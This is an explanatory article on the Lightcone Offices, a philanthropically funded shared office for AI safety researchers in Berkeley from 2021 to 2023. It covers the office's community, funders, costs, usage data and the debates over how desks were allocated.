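# Shared office spaces for AI safety researchers in Berkeley

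## The research community around the Berkeley offices

In a shared office for AI safety researchers, independent researchers funded by grants share desks, meeting rooms and a kitchen with people from several organisations. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Philanthropists usually pay most of the cost of such an office, and the host often provides meals. The host chooses users mainly by what they work on, whereas a commercial co-working company rents space to almost anyone who pays.

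Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind the web forum LessWrong, ran a shared office space called the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, California, from August 2021 to March 2023. Its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, and his colleague Ben Pace explained the closure in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) and described the office as a space for "people working on x-risk/EA/rationalist things". These terms refer to research on existential risk, the charitable movement called effective altruism, and the rationalist internet community, which by 2021 shared many of their members and most of their money.

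### Existential risk, effective altruism and the rationality community

"X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. An engineered pandemic could qualify, but people in these circles worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Developers might train such a system without being able to specify or check exactly what its goals are. If its goals differed from theirs and it was more capable than they were, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

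"EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and to act on the answer. Many of its early members gave to charities that fight malaria and other diseases of poverty, and many still do. Its link to AI comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now. If their lives count as much as ours, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal. Someone who believes AI could cause extinction therefore has a reason to spend charitable money on AI safety research. Critics doubt that anyone can predict the effects of present actions well enough for this argument to guide spending.

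The rationality community grew around LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members wanted to reason better, and they discussed AI risks from early on, largely because Yudkowsky did.

In 2021 Habryka wrote of "this community of rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists", treating the three as one group. That was a fair description of the people Lightcone served in Berkeley, but a person could belong to one of these groups without caring about the others. Many effective altruists worked on farm animal welfare or global health and had no interest in AGI.

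### Berkeley around 2021

Several of the field's older organisations had offices in or near Berkeley. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, did mostly mathematical and conceptual work on alignment. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. At the University of California, Berkeley, the computer scientist Stuart Russell led the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where academics and doctoral students worked on alignment. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a small charity, gave university researchers money and practical help.

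Andrew Critch has worked at or helped found nearly all of them. According to his biography on the website of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking body, Critch took a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, co-founded CFAR, worked as a research fellow at MIRI and then as a research scientist at CHAI, co-founded BERI, and established the fund itself. His career is only one example, but it suggests how closely connected the community was. These connections also make it harder to judge the effect of a shared office, since two researchers who began a project over lunch there might well have met at a workshop or seminar anyway.

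OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most advanced AI systems, were across the bay in San Francisco. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021. Alignment researchers feared what these companies might build, but many of them worked there or hoped to. Habryka, a well-placed insider, believed that the rationality community, effective altruism and ideas about alignment "played a pretty substantial role" in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and the London laboratory DeepMind, though he said he was uncertain about this.

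### How the LessWrong team became Lightcone Infrastructure

By 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of its peak, according to a history of the site on the EA Forum, the main discussion forum of effective altruism. Yudkowsky had turned to fiction around 2013, and Scott Alexander, another of LessWrong's main writers, had moved to his own blog. Habryka founded a new team in 2017 to revive the site. The team relaunched LessWrong on new software late that year, and activity recovered.

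Four years later, Habryka no longer thought a healthy website was enough to address what most held back efforts to improve the long-term future. He explained why on 30 September 2021 in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*. He had talked to more than a thousand users over those years, and for most of them the community was much larger than the site.

His team had already drifted into other work. It had built software that helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund and its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, distribute over $30 million. It had also helped build and run the EA Forum and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and helped with hundreds of local meetups. It had held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people whose work it thought likely to reduce the risk of extinction, and had just opened an office in the Bay Area.

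The old name no longer fitted, and it also caused confusion inside the organisation because "LessWrong" could mean the website, the people who maintained it or the whole staff. Habryka took the new name from physics, where a future light cone is the region of space and time that anything starting from here and now could still reach. He liked it as a symbol of how much a flourishing civilisation might one day fill.

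Under the new structure, Habryka was chief executive of the whole organization, one team ran the website, and a "campus team" worked on building an in-person community. Pace was on the campus team with Habryka and two others, and worked closely with the people who used the office. Legally, Lightcone was still part of CFAR. The two shared a tax filing and the person who prepared it, but otherwise had separate management.

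Habryka made the case for an office in the discussion under the announcement. A reader asked him what else, besides a good website, humanity needed in order to survive. He answered that a campus would allow "really good high-bandwidth communication", by which he meant the fast, full exchange that people have in person. He thought that for AGI to go well, the field would have to do very good research and keep functioning through crises, because he expected about ten more years at least as turbulent as 2020 before AGI arrived. At some point, people who held parts of a solution might also have to negotiate with others who controlled large resources, and do so more coherently than anyone could at present. Habryka called these ideas abstract, and he did not explain how an office would help with crises or negotiations.

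The announcement invited anyone who wanted to build "a 1000-person strong campus" to get in touch. In the comments, a team member described success in five to ten years as a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area, with smaller hubs of 50 to 200 in other cities.

Some readers doubted that the office should be in Berkeley, or that an office was necessary. One had a friend in finance who wanted to move into AI safety but hesitated mainly because every employer seemed to require a move to the Bay Area. The same reader argued that organisations there were competing for the same few people while New York, Austin, Seattle and London were full of qualified candidates with nowhere to apply. The team member conceded much of this, but replied that an office needs organisations to fill it, and the Bay Area already had several. Another commenter, who had advised dozens of organisations as a strategy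 consultant, had noticed no correlation between a team's office arrangements and how well it worked. The commenter admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, as was most of the evidence offered in favour of the office. Lightcone had no data when it went ahead, only a theory about conversation that its staff found plausible.

### The funders

Lightcone could afford to try because money was plentiful. When Habryka announced that salaries would be 30 per cent below what staff could earn in industry, starting at about $150,000, some readers objected that effective altruism had no need to economise. One cited a loose, second-hand figure of about $5 million for every active member of the movement, which reflects the mood of 2021. When a reader of the closure announcement later asked how Lightcone was funded, a staff member replied that most of the money had come from Open Philanthropy and the Survival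 and Flourishing Fund, with a good deal from the FTX Future Fund in 2022.

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of AI safety work outside the AI companies. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It began funding AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

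The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has described itself as a "virtual fund", collects applications, and a changing group of independent assessors recommends grants, which donors then pay. Its main donor has been Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The fund began in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to BERI. For its round in the second half of 2021, when the Lightcone Offices were opening, it expected to distribute between $8 million and $12 million, according to a notice on the EA Forum, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*. The main round of 2026 came to $63.64 million, with Moskovitz now among the donors. Lightcone was in an unusual position because it wrote the software the fund used to allocate its money and also received grants from the fund.

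Sam Bankman-Fried, by then the most famous donor in effective altruism, launched the FTX Future Fund in early 2022 with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he had opened in 2019. FTX, once the second-largest such exchange in the world, collapsed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. It emerged that Bankman-Fried had been moving billions of dollars for his own use while assuring customers that their money was safe. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, he is serving a 25-year sentence, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (AP, 2026).

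The Future Fund ended when FTX collapsed. Lightcone lost a source of income, and Habryka lost much of his remaining trust in the community the office served.

### MATS and its visiting scholars

Some people were at the Lightcone Offices for only a season. Many of them came from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. In 2022 it was called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran it with BERI. Lightcone also supported it.

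*SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, the organisers' call for applicants, describes the programme's design. Scholars began with a remote training course and a short research sprint. Those who went on to the main programme came to Berkeley to work on their own projects. Mentors chose the initial research direction, and scholars were expected to take over choosing it. The 17 mentors included Critch and researchers from MIRI and the laboratories. Each planned to meet a scholar for an hour or two a week, and scholars had seminars and workshops two or three days a week. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, paid scholars $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for completing the main programme.

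Scholars had so little time with their mentors that they depended on one another for everyday conversation about research, and the organisers planned for this. An earlier call, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, argued that a community in which scholars shared both housing and offices could greatly help them develop new ideas. It also reported "promising results" from the space provided for the first cohort, though this was the organisers' own impression after a single round.

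Open Philanthropy paid for much of the programme. It recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*) and $2,047,268 for the third. It therefore helped pay for both the scholars and the office where many of them worked.

The organisers expected scholars to move on to academic research, independent work on grants, or jobs at an alignment organisation. Their 13 examples of such organisations included two with main offices at the Lightcone Offices, FAR and Encultured AI. The list also included OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, companies whose work had prompted the concern about AI safety.

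MATS has since become an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London. By its own count in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, and 75 per cent of its alumni now work in the field. In the Lightcone period it was small and had no such offices. Its scholars came in groups for about two and a half months, among people who had been there since the office opened and expected to remain.

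## How the Lightcone Offices worked and what they cost

Lightcone did not know whether researchers wanted an office, so in August 2021 it rented space in downtown Berkeley from WeWork, a commercial co-working company, and had the office running within three weeks. A conventional lease would have taken longer to sign and bound Lightcone for one to two years.

People came, and the trial became a lasting service in temporary premises. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the team then spent about a year deciding where to move, and for much of that time it wanted to be able to leave WeWork within two months. On 10 March 2022, Habryka and a colleague looked at a 35,000-square-foot building one block from the downtown train station. It belonged to a Buddhist college that rented out some of its spare space for co-working. The director suggested public dialogues between Buddhists and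 rationalists about consciousness. The visitors admired the temple room, but as far as the colleague remembers, they never spoke to the college again.

In 2022 Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, with a loan from Tallinn. It planned to renovate the hotel and then move the office there, and in the meantime its staff had to look after both sites. Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the office, and ideally half, to notice what problems people were having and how the culture was changing.

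The office also had a second floor for five or six months. A staff member spent a couple of weeks furnishing it for a cohort of MATS scholars, hired another support worker, and closed it when demand fell.

On 26 January 2023 Pace told users on the office's Slack that the office would close and would not move to the Inn after all, because Habryka had lost confidence in the wider community that the office served. The last day would be Friday 24 March, with a goodbye party. Pace had asked around beforehand and thought eight weeks was long enough for the scholars to finish their mentorships and for the organisations to make new plans. Anyone who wanted to stay in the building could rent a room directly from WeWork for $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks.

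Pace posted the announcement in an open discussion thread on LessWrong in February, and he and Habryka published their reasons there on 14 March. One commenter believed that the organisations in the office had by then raised money for a new one from Lightcone's funders, and that this had taken only a few weeks. Some users later moved to FAR Labs, another shared office in Berkeley.

### The people who used the office

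Lightcone first mentioned the office publicly in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, which described it as a space for organisations. By January 2023, three organisations had their main office there: FAR, a non-profit doing alignment research; AI Impacts, which studied how and when advanced AI might arrive; and Encultured AI, a start-up.

Many other users came independently. In the summer of 2022, two local members posted a guide for newcomers to Berkeley on the EA Forum, which described Lightcone's members as alignment researchers, longtermist community organisers, and some rationalists. Constellation, the other large shared office downtown, catered more for organisations than for independent researchers and small projects.

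The two groups of users overlapped. The guide listed AI Impacts and Lightcone itself among the organisations with staff at Constellation. AI Impacts must either have moved its main office within the next six months or had people in both places. Some of Lightcone's users could therefore have found desks, lunch and many of the same people a short walk away, which makes it harder to tell what Lightcone's own office added.

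The office provided all meals and had nap rooms, which were never fully dark because the building's fire rules required some lighting to stay visible. The office Slack had public channels as well as channels for individual people and teams.

The MATS scholars stayed for a season. Members could also bring guests, who came for an afternoon or an evening. The guide recommended meals at the shared offices as a good way to meet people.

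Lightcone ran two houses called Lighthouses, where visitors from out of town could book a stay of up to three weeks. A staff member compared them to Airbnbs, since nobody lived there permanently. Visitors usually came to work at the office or to attend a conference or retreat, and the houses spared them from having to find their own housing. The guide advised people to start looking more than three weeks ahead, and a single room within walking distance of downtown cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month. One Lighthouse had already closed when Pace announced the end of the office, and the other stayed open a few more months, until its lease ran out.

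### What the keycard records show

Lightcone published one set of usage data, a graph of how many different people used a keycard to enter the office in each week of 2022 except the first three. Guests had no keycards, and Habryka thought counting them would raise the number of visitors by 30 to 50 per cent.

According to the guide on the EA Forum, an outside source, about 40 people worked at Lightcone in any given week in the summer of 2022 and about 140 had access, so fewer than a third of the people with access came in during a typical week. If all 40 carried keycards, guests would have brought the weekly total to between 52 and 60. Lightcone later recalled that more than 100 people had roughly permanent access. The guide's higher number may include people who were there only for the summer, such as MATS scholars, but neither count comes with a definition.

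Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office while it was open. This includes 200 to 300 people he added for guests, parties and the months outside the graph, so he must have started from roughly 300 people with keycards. That is more than twice the number who had access in the summer of 2022, so many people probably held a card for only part of the year.

These counts leave a lot out. Someone who came in once for lunch adds as much to the weekly figure as someone who worked there for sixty hours, and the guide described a community in which some people worked long hours and came in at weekends. A steady count of 40 could mean the same 40 people every week or a changing group, a difference that matters if colleagues were meant to get to know one another. The figure for guests is a guess by someone who was often there. The most important limitation is that a keycard reader records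 only that a person came through the door, so Lightcone cannot tell from it whether they spoke to anyone or would have worked just as well at home.

### Monthly and total costs

Habryka put the rent at $70,000 a month, food and drink at around $35,000, and contractors' time at about $5,000. His staff's time cost around $75,000 a year, or $6,250 a month. The total was $116,250 a month, or just under $1.4 million a year. The staff figure is half of $150,000, the lowest salary on Lightcone's pay scale, which is consistent with the half a staff post that Habryka assigned to the office in his later accounts.

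In the discussion of the closure, one commenter read all four numbers as monthly costs, although the staff cost was yearly, and so overstated the monthly total by 59 per cent. The commenter arrived at $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year, and asked whether the expense had influenced the decision. Pace answered the question without correcting the sum. Another reader drew up a table that listed staff time correctly, at $6,250 a month, but still gave $185,000 as the monthly total. As a result, the table showed a higher cost for one year ($2.22 million) than for eighteen months ($2.09 million).

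The corrected figure covers an ordinary month with one floor, but Lightcone spent more in practice. With two floors, rent was closer to $140,000 a month, and the food bill also rose. A staff member guessed that the office had cost nearly $3 million in total.

The same person estimated that the furniture cost $136,000. They added up the cost of about 40 standing desks and 40 chairs at $600 each and 20 couches at $1,000 each, then doubled the total to cover rugs, lights and everything else. They thought about half of the furniture would be useful elsewhere.

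These estimates are consistent. The office was open for about nineteen months, which comes to $2.2 million at the ordinary rate. Six months of a second floor adds $630,000, if food costs doubled along with rent. With the furniture, the total is $2.97 million.

Habryka said in June 2023 that the office and the Lighthouses together had cost $2.25 million over the past year. The similarity to the commenter's $2.22 million is a coincidence, because Habryka's figure includes the Lighthouses and the extra floor, while the commenter added up the costs of one floor incorrectly.

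An ordinary month cost about $1,160 per person, or $14,000 a year, if 100 people had access. Using the guide's figure of 140 people, the cost was $830 a month. Most of them were absent in any given week, so it is also fair to divide by the 40 who came in, which gives about $2,900 a month per person, including $875 for food and drink.

Habryka thought the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be. At the lower rent, Lightcone would have paid $46,667 a month, saving $23,333 a month or $280,000 a year. The total monthly cost of the offices would have fallen by a fifth, to about $93,000, or about $930 for each person with access.

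In return for the higher rent, Lightcone could open quickly and leave at short notice. A twelve-month lease at the lower rent would have cost $560,000, the same as eight months at WeWork. If the office had failed within eight months, WeWork would have been cheaper, ignoring any money Lightcone might have recovered by subletting. The office lasted nineteen months, and by then the rent on one floor alone had come to $1.33 million, more than a two-year lease at the lower rent would have cost. The flexible arrangement made sense for a trial, but it became expensive once demand for the office was clear and Lightcone still had not chosen a permanent site.

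### Could the money have done more elsewhere?

Another commenter argued that the $185,000 could have funded more work elsewhere. The commenter assumed that 30 people worked in the office full-time and that each would have got at most a third less done without it, partly because many users could afford to rent a desk in another shared office. On those assumptions, the office added at most ten person-months of work every month. The commenter claimed that the same money could cover salaries, lodging and office space for 50 people in Europe who would otherwise not be doing this work, which would add 50 person-months.

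The European scheme costs $3,700 per person per month. The corrected cost of the office, $116,250, would therefore pay for 31 people under that scheme, which reduces Europe's advantage from five times to about three. This comparison depends on the assumed third, which was only a guess.

| Share of output each user would lose without the office | Person-months the office adds each month | Cost of each added person-month | Cost relative to Europe |
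|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3 | $38,750 | 10.5 times |
| One third | 10 | $11,625 | 3.1 times |
| One half | 15 | $7,750 | 2.1 times |
| Two thirds | 20 | $5,813 | 1.6 times |
| All of it | 30 | $3,875 | 1.05 times |

Assuming 30 full-time users, Lightcone spent $3,875 a month on each, slightly more than the commenter's figure for employing a new person. On these numbers, even if the users would have done nothing without the office, it would at best roughly match the European scheme's value for money.

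The comparison could still favor the office if its users did more valuable work than the new recruits. With a loss of one third, a month of a Berkeley researcher's time would have to be worth a little over three months of a recruit's. That may not hold for the average user, though many people in the field would find it plausible because they think a few researchers account for most of the progress. Pace himself believed that fewer than a dozen people had produced really great work on alignment, and if he was right, most of the people in his office were not among them.

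The commenter's estimate of the cost per recruit in Europe also looks low. MATS was paying its scholars $16,000 for a programme of about two and a half months, or $6,400 a month for the stipend alone. At that rate, the cost of the office would support 18 recruits, and Europe's advantage would fall to 1.8 times. Recruiting would also have taken time. The commenter proposed starting with five people and a budget of $20,000 a month and reaching 50 people by the end of the year, so the scheme would have produced much less in its first year than the comparison suggests.

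Pace objected that the 50 people might achieve very little. In his experience, people who receive free money take it and nominally try to please the donor, which is very different from doing a specific and difficult piece of work. He had hoped that asking MATS scholars to write good LessWrong posts would be enough of an incentive. A few wrote great ones, but the rest of the output was mostly "noise". He guessed that choosing scholars much more strictly would have kept 80 per cent of the value and saved a lot of the money. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where good teams were already at work and newcomers had good reasons to do useful things.

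This doubt about the European scheme is reasonable, but it also applies to the office. The scholars who disappointed Pace had used the office, and Lightcone had rented and furnished a second floor for a cohort of them. If stricter selection would have kept most of the programme's value, it might also have kept most of the office's value at a lower cost.

The two also disagreed about whether money was scarce. The commenter believed a severe shortage of funds was holding back useful work, so any money spent on a Berkeley office was money other projects could not have. Pace was used to two funders with billions of dollars being unable to find enough good projects to support. He expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying for the office at the same price, and he did not think Lightcone's spending had deprived another project of money. If he was right, a funder could have paid for both the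 office and the recruits.

Pace's description fit 2021 and much of 2022 better than the spring of 2023. One of the two funders was presumably FTX, which had collapsed four months before he wrote. By June 2023 Lightcone was seeking $3 million to $6 million for its own work and described funding as "quite tight". The commenter's way of counting therefore became more relevant around the time the office closed, although the commenter's figure was wrong.

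### What users said they gained

Nobody measured how much work users would have lost without the office, so the best available evidence is their own accounts. One MATS scholar who was there over a summer wrote that talking to many researchers and other newcomers had more than tripled how fast they learned about alignment. Taken literally, this means they would have lost over two thirds of their progress by being elsewhere, twice the share that the commenter assumed.

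The scholar was comparing the office with a place where they had known nobody else working on alignment. The office was only one part of the change, since in Berkeley they also had a mentor, seminars and a cohort of people at the same stage. They might have learned nearly as fast with the same people in a rented house. The scholar called the estimate subjective. Learning faster is also different from producing better research, although it may matter more to a newcomer at first.

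Another user, who had worked there since shortly after it opened, thought the office had gone "less-than-optimally" and had advised someone considering a similar space on how to do better.

Pace was disappointed too. He had hoped users would try to help one another become outstanding researchers, and he thought most of them did not. One sign he looked for was whether people made things about the place, such as songs, stories and in-jokes, and soon after the opening he concluded they would not. He believed few new projects had come out of collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together.

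Pace named some exceptions. Alex Mennen gave talks on mathematics, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, ran a series of exercises called Framing Practica. Pace also admired how some of the teams worked together on shard theory, a set of ideas about how training shapes the values of people and AI systems.

Shortly before the announcement, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users for about 45 minutes each. He asked how closing would affect them, how Lightcone could make the change easier, and how they thought the wider community was doing. Their answers made him more hopeful about building things for this community in future, because he learned of several good effects of the office, though he did not publish a list of these effects.

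This is a reason to be careful with his earlier judgement. Pace ran the office and paid attention to its culture, yet after about seventeen months he was still unaware of benefits that came up within twelve hours of conversation. An introduction or advice over lunch can matter a great deal to someone without the host ever hearing of it. He may have missed some new projects for the same reason, though a joint project between people who met at the office would be easier to notice than a useful conversation.

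The interviews have their own bias, because the people Pace spoke to were still using the office, and he was providing it for free and about to take it away. People who had tried the office and left might have answered differently. The interviews are still good evidence that some users valued the office highly, partly for the conversation with other researchers. To find out how much difference the office made, Lightcone would have needed to ask people on arrival what they were working on and with whom, ask again some months later, and put the same questions to applicants who did not get a desk.

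## Deciding who gets a desk and who pays

An office that offers free desks, meals and good company usually attracts more people than it can seat. It can't reduce demand by raising its price, as a commercial office can, so someone has to turn people away. That person's criteria determine who spends time together at the office.

Desks may not have been Lightcone's main constraint. It could hand out far more keycards than it had desks, because most cardholders stayed away in a typical week. But if it had admitted everyone who asked, its users would have been less likely to find useful colleagues there. The admission rules Pace described in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* all concerned what kind of people should be in the office, and he did not mention a limit on numbers.

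### How Lightcone chose its users

People applied to visit the office or to become members. The staff member who handled applications called the process "fairly lightweight" and said most applications contained little information. The standard rejection email told applicants that the decision was not a strong judgement of their work and that they could apply again with a new project. Rejected applicants could also come in to work with a member on a shared project, which helped those who already knew someone there.

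Pace invited people whose work on reducing existential risk the Lightcone team respected or was excited about. He also invited people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists and longtermists, along with those who worked with them. Signs of good standing included widely read research, a major grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and founding an organisation that had achieved a lot. He kept out people who he thought would repel many other users, because they lacked basic social skills or because many people found them scary. He also kept out people who had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault.

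By January 2023, Pace had spent a year basing many of his choices mainly on good standing, and he disliked the result. More and more of the people who qualified did not seem to him to have come because they cared about ethics, and he knew of no great work they had done. The staff may have relied on good standing partly because it was convenient. They could easily spot a grant or a well-known employer on a short application, whereas to judge someone's research they had to read it and form an opinion. The FTX Future Fund also opened in early 2022, so more applicants had a large grant to point to.

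Pace gave a different reason in the discussion of the closure. A reader who recruited people into the field in France had assumed that Lightcone could filter out anyone with bad ideas. Pace replied that the office was there to support the effective altruism community, and that Lightcone could not decide on its own who belonged to it. Anyone who had put in the work to be a member in good standing got in, even if Pace had little respect for them. He tried to ask what a good custodian of the community would do with the office, which was not always what he or Lightcone preferred.

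Pace regularly tried to welcome people from poorly connected parts of the movement, such as the first effective altruist from a particular country or organisation, even when their work did not excite him. He thought the whole community gained when its parts knew one another. He also avoided some parts of the movement based on his own judgement of how ethically they were behaving.

The defence is reasonable if the host trusts the community's opinion of its own members. Pace was losing that trust, and the FTX case showed that it could be misplaced. A large FTX grant counted in an applicant's favour until November 2022, when it emerged that the community had badly misjudged the donor. Lightcone also had more influence over who belonged than Pace's answer suggests. Once people knew that the office admitted those in good standing, having a keycard became a sign of good standing, and Habryka worried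 that the office had strengthened a social hierarchy he did not believe in.

### Habryka's regret about awkward people

In October 2022, while the office was still open, Habryka wrote that he had given in to strong social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but "socially slightly awkward". He thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

Pace's grounds for exclusion covered both bad conduct and an off-putting manner. Refusing someone who has committed sexual assault makes the other users safer, while refusing someone for being awkward only makes them more comfortable, and the office may lose a good researcher. Still, a host who admits one person whom five others avoid could end up with five empty desks. Pace evidently saw the drawback of excluding awkward people too, since he added the word "sadly" when he described this rule.

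Pace wrote of turning away applicants who would be "very repellent to many people", while Habryka wrote of excluding people who were only slightly awkward. If they had the same decisions in mind, Lightcone was stricter in practice than its rule required. Habryka did not say who had put pressure on him or how many people he had excluded. Lightcone already let members bring guests, so it could easily have used a trial week to test whether other users stayed away from a particular person.

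### A user's advice on whom to admit

The long-standing user who had advised someone planning a similar office posted that advice under the closing announcement. They recommended choosing people who want to understand agents (systems that pursue goals, such as people, animals and possibly some AI systems). In their experience, the people who brought curiosity to alignment work shared this interest, while others mainly wanted to avoid disaster. They also recommended people who were improving themselves a lot or wanted to help others improve, and named the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Nate Soares as good examples.

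At least 60 to 70 per cent of users should score highly on each of the two traits. They need not be the same users, so the host can admit some people with only one trait. If 60 per cent of users have each trait, at least 20 per cent will have both, and if 70 per cent have each, at least 40 per cent will have both.

The user wanted a clear majority because it affects what people talk about by default. If five users picked at random from a large office sit down to lunch, and 40 per cent of all users want to understand agents, there is a 32 per cent chance that at least three of the five do. If 65 per cent do, the chance rises to 76 per cent, so most people at most tables would be interested in the subject.

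The user's most important condition was that neither trait should be a proxy for competence or status. A host should be able to name competent or prominent people who would fail the test. If every prominent applicant passes, the host is probably choosing by prominence without admitting it. Good standing in the community clearly fails this condition. Respect for a person's work could meet it, but only if the staff judge the work themselves rather than rely on the applicant's reputation.

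The user also wanted very few people whose main work was field-building, strategy or forecasting. Almost anyone can join a conversation about when AGI will arrive or how to recruit more researchers, but few can follow one about an unfinished proof, so it takes fewer people to turn the conversation towards strategy. If a tenth of users do this work, 41 per cent of the lunch tables will have at least one of them, and if a fifth do, 67 per cent will. The user thought conversations in Lightcone's office turned to these subjects far too often.

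A strict limit would have forced Lightcone to turn away many of its community organisers and many of the forecasters at AI Impacts.

One reader strongly disagreed with choosing people for their interest in agents, because it would lock in a particular paradigm, a shared view of what the problem is and what counts as progress. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. A host who followed the advice strictly might refuse someone who studies the internal workings of neural networks or works on policy, even if that person's work would do more to reduce the risk.

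In reply, a commenter took the advice to be for a single office, perhaps a small one, and saw no harm in one hub for people who think about agents. That answer works if there are offices with other interests nearby. It was weaker in Berkeley, where Constellation catered mainly for organisations and an independent researcher whom Lightcone refused would have had few alternatives.

One commenter also objected to the limit on strategy work. They thought 10 to 20 per cent was fine for an office with one research agenda, but warned that if nobody asked how the technical work would reduce the overall risk, researchers could miss better approaches or do useless work without realising it. The commenter thought the field had too little strategy work and would have supported some offices where 70 per cent of users did it. They did not think it was bad if Lightcone had hosted a lot of it.

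The two positions are compatible if technical and strategy groups work in separate offices, but they conflict over what a single mixed office like Lightcone's should do. The long-standing user had seen how the mix of people there affected conversation, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that a different mix would have produced better research.

### Charging for a desk

The same user suggested that people should pay for their desks, even if grants covered most of the cost. There will always be people lined up for a free desk, so the host has to refuse many of them. The user thought these refusals worsened the unpleasant competition for status, which had worn out the Lightcone team. The user would have let members bring guests freely up to a small allowance and charged for guests beyond it, so that the host would refuse fewer people and fewer would feel hurt.

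In the later discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Lightcone similarly said that charging made social relations less "sycophantic" and that it now preferred to charge wherever it could, even if some worthwhile arrangements fell through.

Some users can afford a fee more easily than others. To cover the office's costs, each of 100 users would have had to pay about $14,000 a year. An organisation that pays a researcher $150,000 a year could cover that fee for less than a tenth of the salary. A MATS scholar on a stipend of about $6,400 a month would have to spend 18 per cent of it on the fee, unless the programme paid.

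Grants can close this gap if researchers are free to spend the money on other things. If a researcher can spend the $14,000 only on a desk, the desk is still free to them, and they will take it even if they rarely use it. If the funder adds the same sum to a general grant, a researcher who works equally well at home can keep the money and leave the desk for someone else. Some of the people who seldom came in would then give up their desks, and Lightcone would not have to judge any of them.

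### One hundred desks and two hundred applicants

To compare choosing by status, by price and by research fit, suppose an office has 100 desks and 200 applicants. Half of the applicants are in good standing in the community, half can afford the full fee, and half want to understand agents, but these are not all the same people. The numbers are invented so that each rule fills the office exactly, and are not estimates of who applied to Lightcone.

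| Applicants | Number | Chosen by status | Chosen by price | Chosen by research fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of well-known, well-funded organisations who study agents | 30 | Desk | Desk | Desk |
| Staff of the same organisations who do other work | 50 | Desk | Desk | No desk |
| Respected independent researchers on small grants who study agents | 20 | Desk | No desk | Desk |
| Newcomers with savings who do other work | 20 | No desk | Desk | No desk |
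| Newcomers without savings who study agents | 50 | No desk | No desk | Desk |
| Newcomers without savings who do other work | 30 | No desk | No desk | No desk |

A host who chooses by status turns away all 100 newcomers, including the 50 who study agents. Applicants learn that a grant from a respected funder or a job at a respected organisation will help them get a desk. They may do good research to get that grant or job, but they may also spend their time meeting people who can help them.

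If the host charges the full fee instead, 80 of the 100 users are the same, but 20 newcomers with savings replace the 20 respected independent researchers. The overlap is this large because I assumed that well-known organisations are also well funded, which is plausible in a field where a few donors supply most of the money. Under this rule, applicants gain most by raising money. One commenter on the closure, who had talked to funders, thought AI safety grantmakers relied mostly on superficial markers and seldom looked closely at technical details. If so, charging a fee partly returns the choice to people who judge by status, though the host no longer has to refuse anyone in person.

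Another drawback of allocating desks by price is that all 100 people who get one could have paid for a desk elsewhere, so the charity's office may make little difference to whether they have a place to work. Of the users chosen by status, 80 could have paid for a desk elsewhere, compared with only 30 of those chosen by research fit. However, charging a fee means that users pay for the office, which frees donors' money for something else.

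When the host chooses by research fit, 50 unknown newcomers get desks and 50 staff of well-known organisations do not. All 100 users study agents, compared with 50 under the status rule and 30 under the price rule. The long-standing user wanted only 60 to 70 per cent of users to study agents. To reach 65, the host would have to pick 65 of the 100 applicants who study agents and 35 of the 100 who do not, and could easily fall back on status to choose them.

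Research fit is also the hardest of the three to check. Once applicants know that the host wants people who are curious about agents, they can learn to sound curious. One user Pace interviewed often could not tell whether newcomers were really interested in some research or were trying to find out how to be rewarded, because both kinds asked such similar questions. For the MATS scholars, Pace suggested a four-day workshop modelled on AIRCS, a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. The staff could get to know the participants and think with them, then invest further in a smaller number of the best. This would give a host much better information than a short application, but it would take far more staff time and still depend on the staff's judgement.

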